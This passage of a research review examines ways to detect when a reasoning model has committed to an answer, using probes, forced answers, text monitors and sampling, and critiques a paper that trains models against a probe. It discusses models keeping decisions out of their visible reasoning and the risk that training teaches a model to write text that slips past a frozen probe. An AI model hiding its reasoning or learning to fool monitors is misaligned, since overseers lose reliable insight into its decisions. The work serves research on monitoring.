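Most of the disagreement ran in one direction. For hints that appealed to somebody's opinion, the panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted only 2 that the panel rejected. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference is systematic. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, it computes

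$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(883-2)^2}{885}\approx877$$

where anything above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. Strictness also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 according to the panel and seventh according to Sonnet.

Young's classifiers didn't measure when a model decided, but one-sided disagreement would help with this. If a strict monitor almost never names an answer before a lenient one does, the text between those two points leans towards the answer without stating it. If the strict monitor often names one first, at least one of the monitors is unreliable.

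The subset for sampling should include most or all of the traces with rare patterns, and a random share of the common ones. The researcher then has to weight the results. If pattern $g$ has $N_g$ traces, and $x_g$ of the $n_g$ sampled ones turn out to be settled, the estimated number of settled answers is

$$\hat S=\sum_g N_g\,\frac{x_g}{n_g}$$

For the final report, let $s$ be the step at which sampling shows the answer to be settled, $d$ the first step from which a method's prediction stays at the final answer, and $n$ the number of steps in the trace. The method fires early if $d<s$ and misses if its prediction never settles on the final answer. Otherwise, its delay is $(d-s)/n$. Sampling at only ten positions narrows $s$ to a range, such as 40% to 50% of the trace, so the method is clearly early only if $d$ falls before that range.

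Scalena and colleagues measured these rates for their stage probes against the commitment boundary. Their Qwen3-14B probe detected 98% of boundaries on MATH-500, with a median delay of 19%. These figures seem to conflict, because a detection means the probe fired within two steps of the boundary, and two steps are rarely a fifth of a trace. Scalena and colleagues also describe the delay as a share of the trace in one place and as a number of steps in another, so it's hard to tell how late the probe usually was.

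### Circular validation

Researchers often train a probe to imitate forced answering, because the probe takes much less compute to run, and then report how well the two agree. High agreement shows that the probe learned its labels, not that the labels were right. Suppose forced answers indicate a decision at 60 of 100 prefixes, and 20 of those 60 answers are placeholders. A probe that learned the labels perfectly would agree with forced answering at all 100 prefixes and be wrong at the same 20. Scalena and colleagues' stage probes face this risk because their labels come from forced answers.

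Two methods can also share mistakes when neither learned from the other. If each is right about 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated, they agree in

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$$

of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in all of them. Agreement of 90% could therefore come from two accurate methods or from two mediocre ones with a common flaw, and the figure alone doesn't tell which.

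*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports a correlation of 0.982 between the model's next-token probabilities for a forced answer and the answers it gave when forced repeatedly. But the software draws the answers from those same probabilities, so the correlation should be high whether or not the model had decided anything.

Repeated forced answers from one trace have the same weakness. Mo and colleagues contrast them with self-consistency, which samples several separate lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer, so the other lines can outvote a mistake in one. Successive forced answers all depend on the same line of reasoning, so a mistake in it can affect all of them.

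Boppana and colleagues avoided direct circularity by training their probe on final answers. However, the probe and the forced answers can still both reflect a temporary preference in the model, so sampled continuations remain the better reference.

### An invented example with 100 traces

Suppose a researcher studies 100 traces on four-option questions, one trace per question, and applies all three methods a quarter of the way through. All figures here are invented. The researcher samples continuations for 63 of the traces. To keep the example short, the researcher calls an answer settled if at least 95% of continuations from this one prefix end in that answer.

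| Methods that name the final answer | Traces | Sampled | Settled among the sampled | Estimated settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Probe and forced answer | 34 | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| Probe and monitor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Probe only | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Forced answer and monitor | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Forced answer only | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitor only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
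| Total | 100 | 63 | 24 | 43 |

Before the extra tests, the probe and the forced answer both match the final answer in 54 traces, and in 34 of those the monitor doesn't. The researcher might conclude that the model had decided in more than half of the traces and had kept its decision out of the text in a third of all traces.

Sampling lowers the first figure to about 43, with a standard error of just under 4. (The unweighted share, 24 of 63 or 38%, is too low because the subset has extra traces from patterns where few answers are settled.) It also shows how each method goes wrong:

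| Method | Names the final answer | Settled | Not settled | Settled answers it fails to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 65 | 39 | 26 | 4 |
| Forced answer | 67 | 38 | 29 | 5 |
| Monitor | 28 | 19 | 9 | 24 |

The probe and the forced answer often match the final answer before it is settled. Even when the two agree, the answer is settled in only 36 of 54 cases. The monitor is less likely to name an answer before it is settled, but it fails to name 24 of the 43 settled answers. These 24 are the new estimate of unstated decisions, down from 34.

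The tests that take less compute help explain the patterns. A text-only baseline, a second language model that sees only the question, predicts the final answer in 24 of the 34 traces where the probe and the forced answer agree but the monitor does not. In those 24 traces, the model being tested may have known the answer to an easy question. Where only the forced answer matches, rewording the forced-answer prompt changes the letter in 7 of 10 traces, which suggests that those letters were placeholders. In the two traces where only the monitor matches, it gives the same letter even when it sees none of the reasoning, so it probably solved the questions itself.

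### Which method to use

The choice depends mostly on what the researcher can access and on the form of the answer:

| Access | Fixed options | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probe at every token, with forced answers and sampling as checks | Forced answers and sampling, with a probe for the stage of reasoning |
| Control over how the text continues | Forced answers, sampling | Forced answers compared by meaning, sampling |
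| Readable trace only | Monitor | Monitor |
| Final reply only | None of the three | None of the three |

The reply alone is a poor substitute for the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the reply would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged a misleading hint. Only 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgement in the reply but not in the trace. In another 11.8%, neither text acknowledged the hint, and the paper recommends monitoring the activations for those.

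Forcing takes little compute, and for open-ended answers it can also find candidates that sampling misses. When *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used the next-token probabilities to list possible forecasts, the list included plausible answers that never appeared in 50 sampled runs.

A monitor is cheap if it reads each trace once. Young paid $48.99 for Sonnet's 10,276 verdicts, or about half a cent each. Judging every prefix of a 100-step trace takes about fifty times as much reading, so it would cost about 25 cents per trace at the same rate. A probe makes more sense for measuring every step of many traces from the same model. Training one took about two GPU-hours per task in *Drop the Act*. Because sampled continuations are expensive, they are best kept for cases where the other methods disagree.

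### Training a model against the probe

*Drop the Act* (May 2026), by Swapnil Parekh and Naman Goyal, goes beyond measurement and uses a probe to train models to stop reasoning once they have an answer. Parekh and Goyal first forced the model to answer at every step and treated the first step with a correct answer as the point of commitment. They labelled every later step performative and trained an attention probe to predict these labels. They then used the probe as a filter during reinforcement learning.

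In their training method, the model attempts each problem eight times, and training strengthens the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Let $r_k$ be 1 if attempt $k$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $\bar p_k$ be the probe's average score for that attempt. If $\bar p_k$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the attempt keeps its reward and gets the weight

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

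where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards after filtering. Otherwise, both its reward and its weight are zero. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and the probe rejects two of those. Then $\mu=0.25$ and $\sigma\approx0.43$. The two remaining correct attempts get a weight of about +1.73, the wrong ones −0.58 and the rejected ones 0. A wrong attempt that the probe rejects also gets 0, so the filter removes its penalty too.

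The probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, not the model in training, as that copy processes the new text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) had used a similar arrangement to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma-3-12B. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the trained model ran together with its probes, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims.

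Parekh and Goyal compared models trained with and without the filter on four tasks. The flagged share is the share of traces that the frozen probe scores at 0.9 or above. In tool use, it is instead the average share of planning blocks within a trace that score 0.9 or above.

| Task | Test cases | Flagged, no filter | Flagged, filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
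| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 500 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 131 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 68 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux | 500 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The abstract reports a reduction in flagged traces of 11% to 100%, but the 100% in mathematics is three traces out of 500. On MMLU-Redux, flagged traces fell from eight to four. The intervals for tool use overlap, so only programming shows a clear reduction, from 35 flagged traces to 10. A length penalty shortened the programming traces more than the filter did but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, which is good evidence that the filter did more than favour short text.

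Whether accuracy held up depends on the measure. For programming, the paper's main table uses the best score during training, which rose from 30% to 37% with filtering. At the end of training, with the most likely token chosen each time, the filtered model solved 24 problems and the unfiltered one solved 28. Either difference could be due to chance, especially with only one training run per condition.

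The definition of commitment can also make a model that fails more often look less performative. A trace that never yields a correct forced answer has no commitment point, so none of its steps count as performative. This helps explain why highly performative programming traces were correct about 33% of the time and the least performative ones about 9%. The paper calls this pattern a "confidence ritual", but the labels alone would produce some pattern of this kind.

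Much of what the probe detected in programming was also visible in the text. Of 43 high-scoring traces, 31 restarted a finished solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", compared with 2 of 72 low-scoring traces and none of the filtered model's. Filtering by repeated headings might have removed much of the same text without a probe.

Two checks used a language model that wasn't given the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 judged 49% of the unfiltered programming traces faithful and 73% of the filtered ones. In side-by-side comparisons, a judge rated the unfiltered trace more padded in 71% of mathematics pairs but only 57% of programming pairs. The probe had flagged almost nothing for removal in mathematics and a great deal in programming, so the judge and the probe were probably detecting different things.

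### Whether the probe still measured the same thing

Training against a probe can teach a model to avoid detection without changing the behaviour, a risk that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats as central to this kind of training. Because the probe reads only the frozen copy's activations, the model in training can't lower its score by rearranging its own, but it can still learn to write text that scores low.

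Parekh and Goyal tested for this on only one of the four tasks, programming, by labelling new traces with fresh forced answers. The original probe separated performative traces from the others with an AUC of 1.000 before, during and after training. That is surprisingly high, since the same probe had reached 0.928 on held-out traces of the original model.

An unchanged AUC also doesn't show that a fixed cutoff still works, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks cases. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a probe that predicts whether a problem's answer can be derived, with a score above zero meaning that it can. After reinforcement learning in ten runs that the paper classes as collapsed, the frozen probe still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but underivable problems now scored between +2 and +13 on average, on the wrong side of the cutoff.

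Something similar may have happened in programming. With the cutoff at 0.9, the filter reduced the flagged share by 72%. With the cutoff at 0.05, the share fell only from 48.9% to 40.5%, a reduction of 17%. Either the filter removed the worst cases and left the milder ones, or the model had learned to write some traces that scored lower without being much different.

A new probe trained on the filtered model gave nearly the same results as the frozen one, with a flagged share of 6.9% compared with 29.0% for the unfiltered model. The frozen probe is therefore less likely to have simply failed, but if the new probe also learned from forced answers, it shares their errors. Activation steering never brought the flagged share below the filtered model's 7.6%, but this comparison adds little because the share in that test was already 8.0% without steering, far below the 26.7% reported for the unfiltered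 model.

The frozen probe reads a copy of the original model, so it can't show when the trained model settles on an answer. The filtered model might decide at the same point as before and write less afterwards, or it might decide earlier and check less. Sampling continuations from both models at matching points in a few dozen traces would distinguish these two cases.
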